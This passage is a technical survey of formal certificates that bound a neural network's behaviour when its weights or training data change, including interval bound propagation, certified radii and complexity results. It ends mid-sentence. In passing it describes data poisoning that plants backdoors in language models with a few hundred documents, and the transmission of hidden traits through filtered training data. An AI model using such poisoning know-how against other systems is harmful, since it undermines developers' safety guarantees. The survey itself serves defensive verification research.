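# Formal certificates for neural networks under bounded weight changes and bounded data poisoning

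## The three kinds of guarantee and the terms they use

A formal certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property in every case of a specified kind. There are usually infinitely many such cases, whereas testing gives evidence only about the inputs tried and others like them. Most certificates hold the network fixed and let its inputs vary. Two newer families let the network itself vary. One allows its weights to change within limits, and the other allows changes to its training data.

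Both bear on a practical problem with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People often adapt these models by training them a little further, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that this removes safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to prove that no modest amount of further training can undo an important property. Describing what such a proof would have to cover requires some notation.

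### Networks, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function of two things: an input $x$ and a long list of numbers $\theta$, its weights. Write its output as $f(x, \theta)$. In the simplest design the computation runs through layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a further list of weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

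$$z^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} z^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad z^{(0)} = x.$$

The last layer usually omits $\sigma$. $\sigma$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

Training sets the weights. It begins from some starting values and repeats a small correction many times. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the output is on an example, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the other way:

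$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\left(f(x, \theta^{(t-1)}), y\right).$$

Here $B$ is a small batch of examples and $\alpha$, the learning rate, scales the step. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, write the whole training procedure as $\theta = M(D)$, where $D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ is the resulting checkpoint, one saved setting of all the weights. They fix the order of the examples, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so that the checkpoint depends only on the dataset. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get the same effect by sorting the examples before training and fixing the random seed.

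Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from an already trained checkpoint $\theta_0$, usually on a small dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs fewer resources. It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $m$. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, where $d$ is as high as 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, but low-rank adaptation at rank two trains only 49,152 numbers for it.

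Even a rank-one update $BA$ can change every entry of $W_0$, and by any amount unless the entries of $A$ and $B$ are bounded. If the entries of $A$ are at most $a$ in magnitude and those of $B$ at most $b$, then the entries of $BA$ are at most $rab$ in magnitude.

### Why one verified checkpoint is not enough

$P(\theta)$ denotes the claim that the model with weights $\theta$ has the property of interest, such as an error rate of at most 10% on some task. A proof of $P(\theta_0)$ covers only the weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies.

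Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the data look irrelevant to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that was not plain numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the owl prompt produced no such shift. A correct proof about the original checkpoint's owl preference would not have applied to the fine-tuned one.

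One response is to verify again after each update. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses parts of the old proof, which in the best case cuts the running time to 0.16% of the original. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the tree of cases that the earlier proof worked through. Both methods require the new checkpoint, and a developer who publishes a model's weights will never see most of the checkpoints that other people make from them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) also write in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that thorough re-validation is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because data are missing.

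### Describing what may change

A guarantee given in advance needs a description of the permitted changes. For weights this is a region around $\theta_0$. A box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit, $\theta_i^L \le \theta_i \le \theta_i^U$. A norm ball contains every setting within some distance $\rho$ of the checkpoint:

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\|_p \le \rho.$$

With $p = 2$, this is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest absolute change to any one weight, so the ball is a box with equal sides. The two distances can differ greatly in high dimensions. If every weight of a billion-weight model moves by 0.001, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.001, but the $\ell_2$ distance is about 32.

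For data, most of the work concerns poisoning, in which an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Levine and Feizi measure the damage by the symmetric difference $|D \ominus D'|$, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two datasets. Adding an example therefore counts as one change, while altering one counts as two because it removes the original and adds a new version. Sosnin and colleagues count a replaced example once, so budgets from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same attack. They also distinguish bounded attackers, who can shift each chosen example only slightly, from unbounded ones, who can insert anything.

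The poisoning budget $k$ is the largest number of changes the attacker is assumed to make. Researchers used to think of it as a percentage of the training set, but a count may suit language models better. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The number was about the same for a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion, though the larger model trained on over 20 times more data.

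### The three statements

Let $T$ be a weight region containing $\theta_0$, let $c(x, \theta)$ be the class the model predicts for input $x$, and let $F(\theta_0, D')$ be the checkpoint a fine-tuning run produces from dataset $D'$ under stated limits.

(a) Every weight setting in the region has the property:

$$\forall \theta \in T: \; P(\theta).$$

(b) Every dataset within $k$ changes of $D$ gives the same prediction on $x$:

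$$\forall D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le k: \; c(x, M(D')) = c(x, M(D)).$$

(c) Every dataset whatever, used in a limited fine-tuning run from $\theta_0$, gives a model with the property:

$$\forall D': \; P(F(\theta_0, D')).$$

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define both (a) and (c), where $P$ is an upper limit on an average score such as the error rate. Levine and Feizi prove (b) for one training method. Statement (c) cannot guarantee how well the new model does at its new task, because the dataset can be anything, including nonsense. It also requires the original checkpoint to have the property, because $D'$ could be empty.

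A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows how far apart (b) and (c) can lie. Suppose $w$ starts at 1, the model answers "yes" to a certain input whenever $w$ is above zero, and the property is that it answers "yes". Training is one step, $w = 1 - \alpha \bar{g}$, where $\bar{g}$ averages the examples' gradients after clipping each to lie between −1 and 1. The original dataset holds 100 examples that the model already fits, so their gradients are zero. An attacker removes $q$ of them and adds $s$ hostile ones, each with the worst possible gradient, 1. With $\alpha = 2$ the result is

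$$w = 1 - \frac{2s}{100 - q + s},$$

which stays above zero as long as $q + s < 100$. So (b) holds with a budget of 99 changes, which sounds generous. But (c) is false, since a dataset of nothing but hostile examples gives $w = -1$. Cut the learning rate to 0.5 and no dataset can push $w$ below 0.5, which makes (c) true. The limits on the training run did that, and the quality of the data had nothing to do with it.

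### From a few altered examples to a dataset of the attacker's choosing

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has an entry for *training data control*, which describes an attacker who controls "some or all" of a model's training data. Statement (b) is about an attacker who controls some of the data, not a fine-tuner, who controls all of it.

A guarantee of kind (b) could serve as one of kind (c) only if its budget covered replacing the whole dataset. Swapping $n$ original examples for $n$ new ones takes $2n$ changes in Levine and Feizi's count, and a larger replacement set takes more. The training procedure in (b) would also have to be the fine-tuning run itself, and the property would have to concern the predictions that the certificate covers.

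Existing methods for (b) fall far short of such budgets, partly because their designers had no reason to seek them. A poisoning defence is supposed to learn from $D$, and a prediction that survives replacing all the data cannot depend on $D$. Levine and Feizi split the training set into disjoint shards, train a model on each and take a vote. Their certified radius, the largest budget for which the proof holds, is at most half the number of shards. If every shard holds at least one example, the radius is at most $n/2$, a quarter of the budget needed to replace the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 50,000 training images, they certified at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions.

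For a safety property, by contrast, a developer may well want the answer to a dangerous request to stay the same whatever the fine-tuning data contain, while all other answers remain free to change. This is a reasonable goal, but a larger poisoning budget is an awkward way to specify it. Statement (b) is better suited to a company that fine-tunes on data it mostly trusts but worries about a few bad documents.

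### From a region of weights to every fine-tuned model

The route from (a) to (c) is more direct. Define the reachable set as all the checkpoints in which the limited run could end:

$$R = \{F(\theta_0, D') : D' \text{ any dataset}\}.$$

Statement (c) is then just the claim that $P$ holds throughout $R$. If $T$ contains $R$, a proof of (a) is a proof of (c), and nobody has to reason about datasets any further. Sosnin and colleagues state the general principle as an inequality. For any score $J$ that measures how badly a model violates the property, and any region $\Theta$ that contains every checkpoint obtainable from the permitted datasets $\mathcal{T}(D)$,

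$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J(M(D')) \le \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta).$$

If the permitted datasets are those within $k$ changes of $D$, the same argument yields (b). The argument has slack because a simple region, such as a box, will include weight settings that no dataset leads to. If one of those settings is bad, (a) is false even when (c) is true.

There are two ways to make sure that $T$ contains $R$. One is to calculate how far training can move the weights. If each step clips the batch gradient to length at most $g$, then $N$ plain gradient steps move the weights a straight-line distance of at most $\alpha g N$. For example, a thousand steps with learning rate $\alpha = 0.00001$ and $g = 1$ stay within 0.01 of $\theta_0$. Without clipping, limiting the number of steps does not bound this distance, because one extreme example can produce a huge gradient.

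The other way is to force the result into $T$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace the weights an update produces with the nearest weights inside a certified region. The guarantee then holds for any data and any training algorithm, but only if the person running the fine-tuning applies that correction. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce this, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip it.

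Either way, (a) still needs a proof. Formal verification of neural networks began with the easier case, where inputs vary and weights stay fixed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One was that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Even there, exact answers take a lot of computation. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so exact methods can be expected to run slowly in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its value through or returns zero, so a naive search may have to check up to $2^{300}$ cases for a network with 300 ReLUs, the size of the aircraft networks. Their algorithm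 avoids most of this case splitting in practice.

Many later methods are sound but not complete. They compute a set that contains every possible output, and may contain others, then check whether the property holds for the whole set. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes such a set by passing lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. If the check succeeds, the property is proved, but a failed check is inconclusive because the output that violates the property may be one that the network can never produce.

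*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this to changing weights. It replaces each weight with an interval and verifies the resulting network once. The result stays valid as long as updates keep every weight inside its interval. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the computed limits, so the intervals must be narrow enough for the check to succeed.

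## Bounding a network's output while its weights vary within a box

Interval bound propagation can check a whole box of weight settings at once by doing the network's ordinary arithmetic on intervals. The technique comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting. To find a lower limit on the probability that a network drawn from such a distribution is safe, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew sample settings, put a box around each and checked whether every network in the box was safe. They then merged any overlapping boxes that had passed and added up the probabilities.

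Fine-tuning does not draw weights from a known distribution, so those probabilities are of little use for it. The check on a single box still applies without changes.

### The calculation, layer by layer

Suppose a weight $w$ lies between $w^L$ and $w^U$, and the value $z$ that it multiplies lies between $z^L$ and $z^U$. With either factor held still, the product changes in a straight line as the other moves. Its extremes therefore lie at the corners:

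$$\min\{w^L z^L,\, w^L z^U,\, w^U z^L,\, w^U z^U\} \;\le\; wz \;\le\; \max\{w^L z^L,\, w^L z^U,\, w^U z^L,\, w^U z^U\}.$$

The method needs all four corners because either factor may be negative. If $w$ is in $[-1, 2]$ and $z$ is in $[3, 4]$, the corner products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so $wz$ lies in $[-4, 8]$.

The method then adds the lower limits of all the products and the bias to get a lower limit for the unit's sum, and adds the upper limits to get an upper limit. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval, and $[-4, 8]$ becomes $[0, 8]$. That interval then goes into the next layer.

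The last layer gives an interval for each class's score. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limit for every other class, no weight setting in the box changes the prediction. Wicker and colleagues note that merging this comparison with the last layer works slightly better. Suppose two classes have scores $1.1h$ and $h$, where the hidden value $h$ is in $[0.9, 1.1]$. Bounded separately, the scores lie in $[0.99, 1.21]$ and $[0.9, 1.1]$, which overlap, so the check fails. The merged version bounds their difference, $0.1h$, which is at least 0.09, so the first class always scores higher.

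The same calculation can bound a loss instead of a class score. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) passes a fixed test example through a network with interval weights to get lower and upper limits on the example's loss. The losses for any two weight settings in the box therefore differ by at most the gap between these limits.

### Depth, width and spurious spread

In a chain of two units with an input of 1 and both weights in $[0.9, 1.1]$, the first unit's value lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and the second's in $[0.81, 1.21]$. With 32 such units, the output lies between $0.9^{32}$ and $1.1^{32}$, or about $[0.03, 21]$. The output reaches these two ends when every weight is 0.9 or every weight is 1.1, so no valid method could give a narrower interval. To keep the output within about 10% of 1, each weight has to stay within about 0.3% of its starting value of 1.

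Wide layers cause a different problem. If a unit takes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight can move by 0.01, the sum can move by about 41. Some weight settings in the box produce this change, but a fine-tuning run that stays inside the box may not be able to reach them. If a run can move the weights by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.01, it can shift one weight by 0.01 but not all of them, and the sum can move by at most 0.64. The smallest box that contains this ball of weight settings must still let each weight move by 0.01, so replacing the ball with the box makes the bound larger by a factor of 64, the square root of 4,096.

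Some of the spread in the computed bounds is spurious, even for the box. If two units each copy a hidden value $h$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so it computes the bounds as $0.9 - 1.1$ and $1.1 - 0.9$ and returns $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

Errors like this compound with depth. Suppose two values, each in $[-1, 1]$, pass through a layer that rotates the pair by 45 degrees and then a layer that rotates it back, with no ReLUs. The second layer restores the original values, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1.41, 1.41]$ after the first layer and $[-2, 2]$ after the second. After 16 such pairs of layers, or 32 layers in total, the computed interval is 65,536 times too wide, even though the weights never vary. Real networks are not made of rotations and their inverses, but they also combine correlated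 values with positive and negative weights throughout, and interval arithmetic discards the correlations.

### Keeping track of where values came from

A tighter method bounds each value in the network above and below by linear functions of earlier quantities, so copies of the same quantity can cancel. In the subtraction example, both bounds are $w - w$, which is 0.

Products of unknowns are not linear, so they need extra treatment. Wicker and colleagues use a standard inequality, due to McCormick. Neither $w - w^L$ nor $z - z^L$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

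$$wz \;\ge\; w^L z + z^L w - w^L z^L.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$ and $z$. A similar argument gives an upper bound. If $w$ and $z$ both lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$, the lower bound is 0.99 at the center of the box, where the true product is 1. Its largest error is 0.04, at the corner where $w$ and $z$ are both 1.1.

In the experiments of Wicker and colleagues, the gain from linear limits was modest. One network, with a single hidden layer of 512 units, gave collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. For one of its properties, the proven lower bound on the safety probability was 97.01% with intervals, which took 117 seconds, and 98.67% with linear limits, which took 628 seconds. Because the network had only one hidden layer, errors had little depth to build up through.

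They also tested networks on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, this time using intervals and letting both weights and pixels vary. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they proved a safety probability above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. They let pixels vary by only 0.001 in the networks with two hidden layers, compared with 0.025 in those with one. They also scaled each weight's interval to the spread of that weight's distribution, so the results do not give a single certified radius for all weights.

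Sosnin and colleagues found a further obstacle when they adapted CROWN, a widely used linear method, to interval weights. CROWN works backwards from the output. To get an upper limit on a score, it uses a unit's upper line if the outgoing weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. When a weight's interval includes zero, neither line gives a valid bound for the whole interval. Their version keeps the coefficients as intervals, which is sound but brings back some of the looseness. Small weights are the most affected, because if each weight can move by $\varepsilon$, the interval for any weight smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude includes zero.

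### Certified radii that shrink with every layer

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, avoid the product problem by letting only one layer's weights change. Nothing before that layer moves, so its incoming values $z$ are known exactly and its sums are linear in the changed weights. Only the ReLUs after it need approximating. If a ReLU's input $y$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, its output lies between two parallel lines:

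$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l).$$

Replacing every later ReLU with these lines puts each class score between two linear functions of the changed weights. The extremes of a linear function over a box have a simple formula. If no weight moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the upper limit on score $j$ rises by $\varepsilon \|\Lambda_j\|_1 \|z\|_1$, where $\Lambda_j$ lists how strongly each unit in the changed layer feeds into that limit, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of magnitudes. Binary search then finds the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the predicted class still wins. Measuring the change in each row of weights by Euclidean distance gives another version of the formula, which avoids the factor of 64 in the example above.

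Weng and colleagues computed these radii for ten-layer networks and compared them with the weight changes made by a known attack. The attack alters the network's answers on chosen images but not on others.

| Layer changed | MNIST: certified radius | MNIST: attack size | CIFAR-10: certified radius | CIFAR-10: attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
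| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

At the last layer the calculation is exact, because no ReLU follows the changed weights and each class has its own row of them. The ninefold gap between attack size and certified radius there on MNIST must therefore come from the attack, which has to do more than flip one answer. At layer 7 the gap is about 21,000-fold. Weng and colleagues attribute this both to the linear limits loosening as they pass through more layers and to earlier layers really being more vulnerable. The attack sizes suggest that looseness is the main cause, since they fall by less than half over the four layers from the last back to layer 7, while the certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000.

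Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, which makes the output harder to bound. Weng and colleagues use the linear formula until they reach a second changed layer, then switch to intervals, which miss the cancellations that the formula captures.

They also used the radii to limit rounding. When they rounded weights to fewer bits to save memory, they kept the rounding within the median certified radius of 100 training images. For an eight-layer network that reads house numbers, this raised test accuracy by around 10% over rounding without the limit. The result shows that the radii are informative, but it does not certify the rounded network, because about half of the 100 images have radii smaller than the median.

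### Multiplying norms

Simpler limits come from asking how much each layer could amplify a disturbance. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, start, like Weng and colleagues, with a single changed layer. If each weight in layer $N$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, each sum in that layer moves by at most $\varepsilon\|z\|_1$. A later layer with weight matrix $W$ can enlarge the biggest disturbance by at most its largest row sum, meaning the sum of the magnitudes in one row. Write $r(W)$ for that number. In a network of $L$ layers with $N < L$, the gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ then moves by at most

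$$\varepsilon \,\|z\|_1 \; r(W^{N+1}) \cdots r(W^{L-1}) \; \|W^L_i - W^L_j\|_1 ,$$

where $W^L_i$ is the row of last-layer weights for class $i$.

The bound is quick to compute and easy to differentiate, so it can be part of a training loss. It ignores inactive ReLUs and values that cancel. In the subtraction example, it allows the output to move by 0.2 in either direction, as interval bounds do, whereas the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues give exactly 0.

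For changes in every layer, Tsai and colleagues add up one such term per layer. As printed, that formula is not sound. It measures the signal reaching each later layer by raising every weight by $\varepsilon$ (assuming positive inputs), but raising one weight can lower a later value if a negative weight follows. A very small network shows the failure:

- The input is 1, and two hidden units have weights of 1 and 1.
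- A third unit subtracts the second value from the first, with weights of 1 and −1.
- Two class scores multiply the result by 1 and by 0.

The original gap between the scores is 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.464 on the gap. However, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 in the first layer, 1.1 and −0.9 in the second, and 1.1 and −0.1 in the third give a gap of $(1.1 \times 1.1 - 0.9 \times 0.9) \times 1.2 = 0.48$, which exceeds that limit. An easy repair is to use interval upper limits for the signals, which gives a correct limit of 0.50.

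Tsai and colleagues measured accuracy under attack in their main experiment, so its results do not depend on the formula being sound. They trained four-layer MNIST networks with a loss that penalised this worst-case term and large row and column sums. They used 200 steps of gradient ascent to search for damaging weight changes. Averaged over the attack sizes tested, the best network kept about twice as much accuracy as an ordinary one. This is evidence that training can make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, though a stronger attack might have lowered accuracy further.

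### The smallest change that produces a given output

A certified radius is a lower limit on the smallest harmful weight change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, approach the problem from the other side, with an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen set of output scores. They assume that the layers after it are locally invertible, so that from the chosen scores one can work back to the shift $v$ needed in the changed layer's output. For a single input, with $z$ the vector entering that layer, the smallest change is

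$$\Delta W = \frac{v z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_2 = \frac{\|v\|_2}{\|z\|_2},$$

measured as the straight-line distance over all the weights in the layer. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $z$ gives back $v$, so the change does what it should. It is small when the needed shift is small or the incoming values are large.

The matrix $v z^\top$ has rank one. More generally, Evans and Tanner show that the smallest weight change that alters the outputs for $k$ inputs, while preserving the outputs for the rest of a given set, has rank at most $k$. Low-rank adaptation of rank one could therefore represent the smallest change to a single answer exactly, so a limit on rank alone offers no protection.

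The formula is not a certificate, for two reasons. First, it finds the smallest change that produces one particular set of scores, but many other sets would also flip the answer, and some may need a smaller change. Second, it requires inverting the activations, and a ReLU's input cannot be recovered when its output is zero. Evans and Tanner offer workarounds for ReLU networks, but these give an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, and a certificate needs a lower bound.

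They tested the formula on a small five-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of zeroing them and so remain invertible. In each test, they retrained a single layer to flip one answer, with a penalty on the size of the change. With a medium penalty, the answer flipped at a change of 0.110 for layer 4 and 0.112 for layer 5, where the formula gave 0.104 and 0.105. With a heavier penalty, every change stayed below the formula's value and no answer flipped.

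When several layers may change, Evans and Tanner use a cruder limit. The margin $\gamma$ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. Any change $\Delta\theta$ that flips the answer must satisfy

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|_2,$$

so the answer is safe within a distance of $\gamma / (\sqrt{2} L)$. This is sound if $L$ holds throughout the region. For a large network Evans and Tanner estimate it at the checkpoint, where it may be too low. In the 32-layer chain above, with all weights at 1, the output changes at a rate of 1 with respect to each weight, but with all weights at 1.1 the rate is about 19.

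Their example is ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, tested on one image with a margin of 2.55. The estimated $L$ is about 564, which gives a radius of about 0.003. They then pruned the network, setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.002 and did not change the answer. The answer changed at 17%, after a move of 0.091, nearly 30 times the radius. Pruning moves the weights in only one direction, so a change smaller than 0.091 in another direction might also change the answer.

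Spreading changes over several layers can reduce the total change needed to alter a network's answer. Evans and Tanner retrained the first $k$ layers of a ten-layer network without nonlinearities together to alter one answer, and the total change needed fell as $k$ grew. Radii computed separately for each layer therefore do not give a guarantee for the whole network.

The largest network Evans and Tanner examined was the language model Phi-2. They estimated how far the rank of its weight matrices could be reduced from 2,560 before its outputs changed on their validation samples. The threshold was a rank of about 2,100 under the cruder limit and about 1,900 under a linearised version of the exact formula, which they describe as a tool for measuring sensitivity, not a formal certificate. By the linearised measure, later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones, the reverse of what the certified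 radii of Weng and colleagues suggest. The networks and the measures of distance differ, but this is another reason not to assume that those radii show where a network is actually vulnerable.

### What exact answers would cost

All the bounds so far are approximate. When the weights are fixed, slower methods such as Reluplex give exact answers. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, so such an input is quick to check once found but, as far as anyone knows, can be slow to find. Proving that no such input exists is co-NP-complete.

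Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether some weight setting in a box gives a bad output is complete for the existential theory of the reals, written $\exists\mathbb{R}$. When only inputs vary, each unknown is multiplied by a constant. When weights vary, unknowns multiply each other, and the output of a deep chain becomes a polynomial of high degree. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ covers every problem that can be restated as whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and "complete" means that the weight problem is in this class and as hard as any other problem in it. The class contains NP and may be larger, partly because a solution may be irrational, like the $w$ in $w \times w = 2$, and so cannot be checked by simply writing out its digits.

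The problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even for networks with no nonlinearity, whose units just output their weighted sums. With fixed weights, the output of such a network is easy to bound because it is a single linear function of the input. The problem stays $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete when the permitted change in the weights shrinks like any fixed power of $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of weights.

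The proof builds a network that encodes a system of equations. The network's only input is fixed at 1, so a weight on an edge from the input appears as the value of a unit. To encode $a \times b = 1$, Wurm uses the same weight $q$ on two edges. One edge multiplies $a$ by $q$ and the other multiplies the input by $q$, which gives the values $qa$ and $q$. Requiring $qa = 1$ and $q = b$ forces $a \times b = 1$. Sums are easier because the condition on the outputs can state them directly. A weight setting that meets every condition exists exactly when the equations have a solution.

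A certificate must instead show that every setting in the box is safe. Wurm proves that deciding this for ReLU networks is complete for $\forall\mathbb{R}$, the universal counterpart of $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which covers questions about whether a polynomial condition holds for all real values. The construction adds up the absolute errors in a system of equations, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(e) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-e) = |e|$. The network counts as safe if the total is always above zero, which is true exactly when the equations have no solution.

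Many exact verifiers translate the network into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Wurm shows that no such translation can handle variable weights without growing enormously, unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP.

Wurm also classifies the backdoor trigger problem, which is to decide whether some patch of pixels forces a chosen answer on every image in a region. When pixel values come from a finite list, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" This class is one level above NP. Even a tool that solved ordinary verification problems instantly could not solve this one with a modest number of calls, unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are the same. When pixel values are continuous, the problem is still in $\Sigma_2^P$, but whether it is as hard remains open.

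### When the inputs are a fixed list

A property such as "accuracy on these 1,000 questions is at least 90%" concerns a finite list of inputs, so the relevant results are those that still hold when the inputs are fixed.

| What varies | Question | Inputs from a region | Fixed list of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Is every ReLU output safe? | co-NP-complete | Easy: run the network on each |
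| Weights in a box | Is some output bad, without nonlinearity? | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Weights in a box | Is every ReLU output safe? | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Trigger from a finite alphabet | Does one patch force the chosen answer on all inputs? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | In NP |

All the results for weights still hold because Wurm's proofs use a single fixed input. The trigger problem becomes easier because anyone who guesses a patch can test it by running the network on each listed input.

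Wurm's proof requires a weight that the network uses twice. Convolutional networks reuse weights by applying the same small set all over an image, and language models do so by applying the same matrices to every word. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard for a plain network that uses each weight once.

With ReLUs, exact verification over a box of weights is at least as hard as ordinary verification, even when the input is fixed. If an input fixed at 1 feeds $n$ units through $n$ variable weights, those units can take any values in a box, exactly like variable inputs. They can then feed a network whose other weights are fixed. Proving the combined network safe for every weight setting is the same as proving the fixed network safe for every input in the box.

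Computers store weights with finite precision, which lowers the problem's complexity class. A box then contains finitely many weight settings, so one that violates the output bound has a finite description and can be checked by running the network. For a fixed list of inputs, deciding whether such a setting exists is in NP. Trying every setting is still infeasible, because their number is exponential in the number of weights. Wurm notes a similar drop in complexity for repairing a network by changing a few weights, when those weights must come from a finite grid.

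### Random noise and sound shortcuts

Hard instances can depend on precisely chosen weights, which a little noise would disrupt. If so, trained networks, whose weights are irregular, might be easier to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines this possibility for the ordinary problem, in which the inputs vary. An adversary picks a network, random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) then shifts every weight independently, and the verifier must decide whether the output stays below a threshold for every input in a box.

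No exact verifier can do this in a reasonable average time for every starting network unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with a small chance of error. Few researchers expect NP to be contained in BPP. The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ clauses into a network whose largest output depends on how many clauses can be true together. The largest outputs of safe and unsafe networks then differ by an amount proportional to $m$. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below 0.04% for the smallest formulas in the proof.

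Soltanalian adds noise to the weights once, before verification begins, and then keeps them fixed. The result does not apply to a fixed list of inputs, because running the noisy network on each one is enough to verify them. Soltanalian also says explicitly that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Both kinds of hardness result apply to methods that must decide every instance correctly, but not to methods that may return "unknown". Interval bound propagation, for example, is sound and takes only a few times as long as running the network, however hard the instance. Under the usual assumptions about these complexity classes, though, any fast and sound method must fail to certify some true properties. The theorems do not establish how often this happens for trained networks, including those trained to be easy to certify. Wurm's construction also depends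 on whether a total can reach exactly zero, so it leaves open how hard the problem is when every safe network clears the threshold by a wide margin.

The remaining methods Wurm lists include relaxations from polynomial optimisation and the splitting of weight intervals. Splitting works well on small examples. Cutting the interval $[0.9, 1.1]$ into ten equal pieces and checking each one separately shrinks the spurious $[-0.2, 0.2]$ from the subtraction example to $[-0.02, 0.02]$. But each weight split this way multiplies the number of boxes by ten, so splitting every weight in a network with only 20 weights would require $10^{20}$ checks. In a network of useful size, most intervals therefore have to stay whole.

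## Finding a safe region of weights and keeping updates inside it

Checking a box of weight settings requires someone to choose the box first. A developer who wants to leave room for fine-tuning has to find the largest box that passes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a method for finding it and a simple rule that keeps every later update inside it.

### Searching for the largest safe box

They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set $T$ of weight settings that contains the checkpoint $\theta_0$ and satisfies

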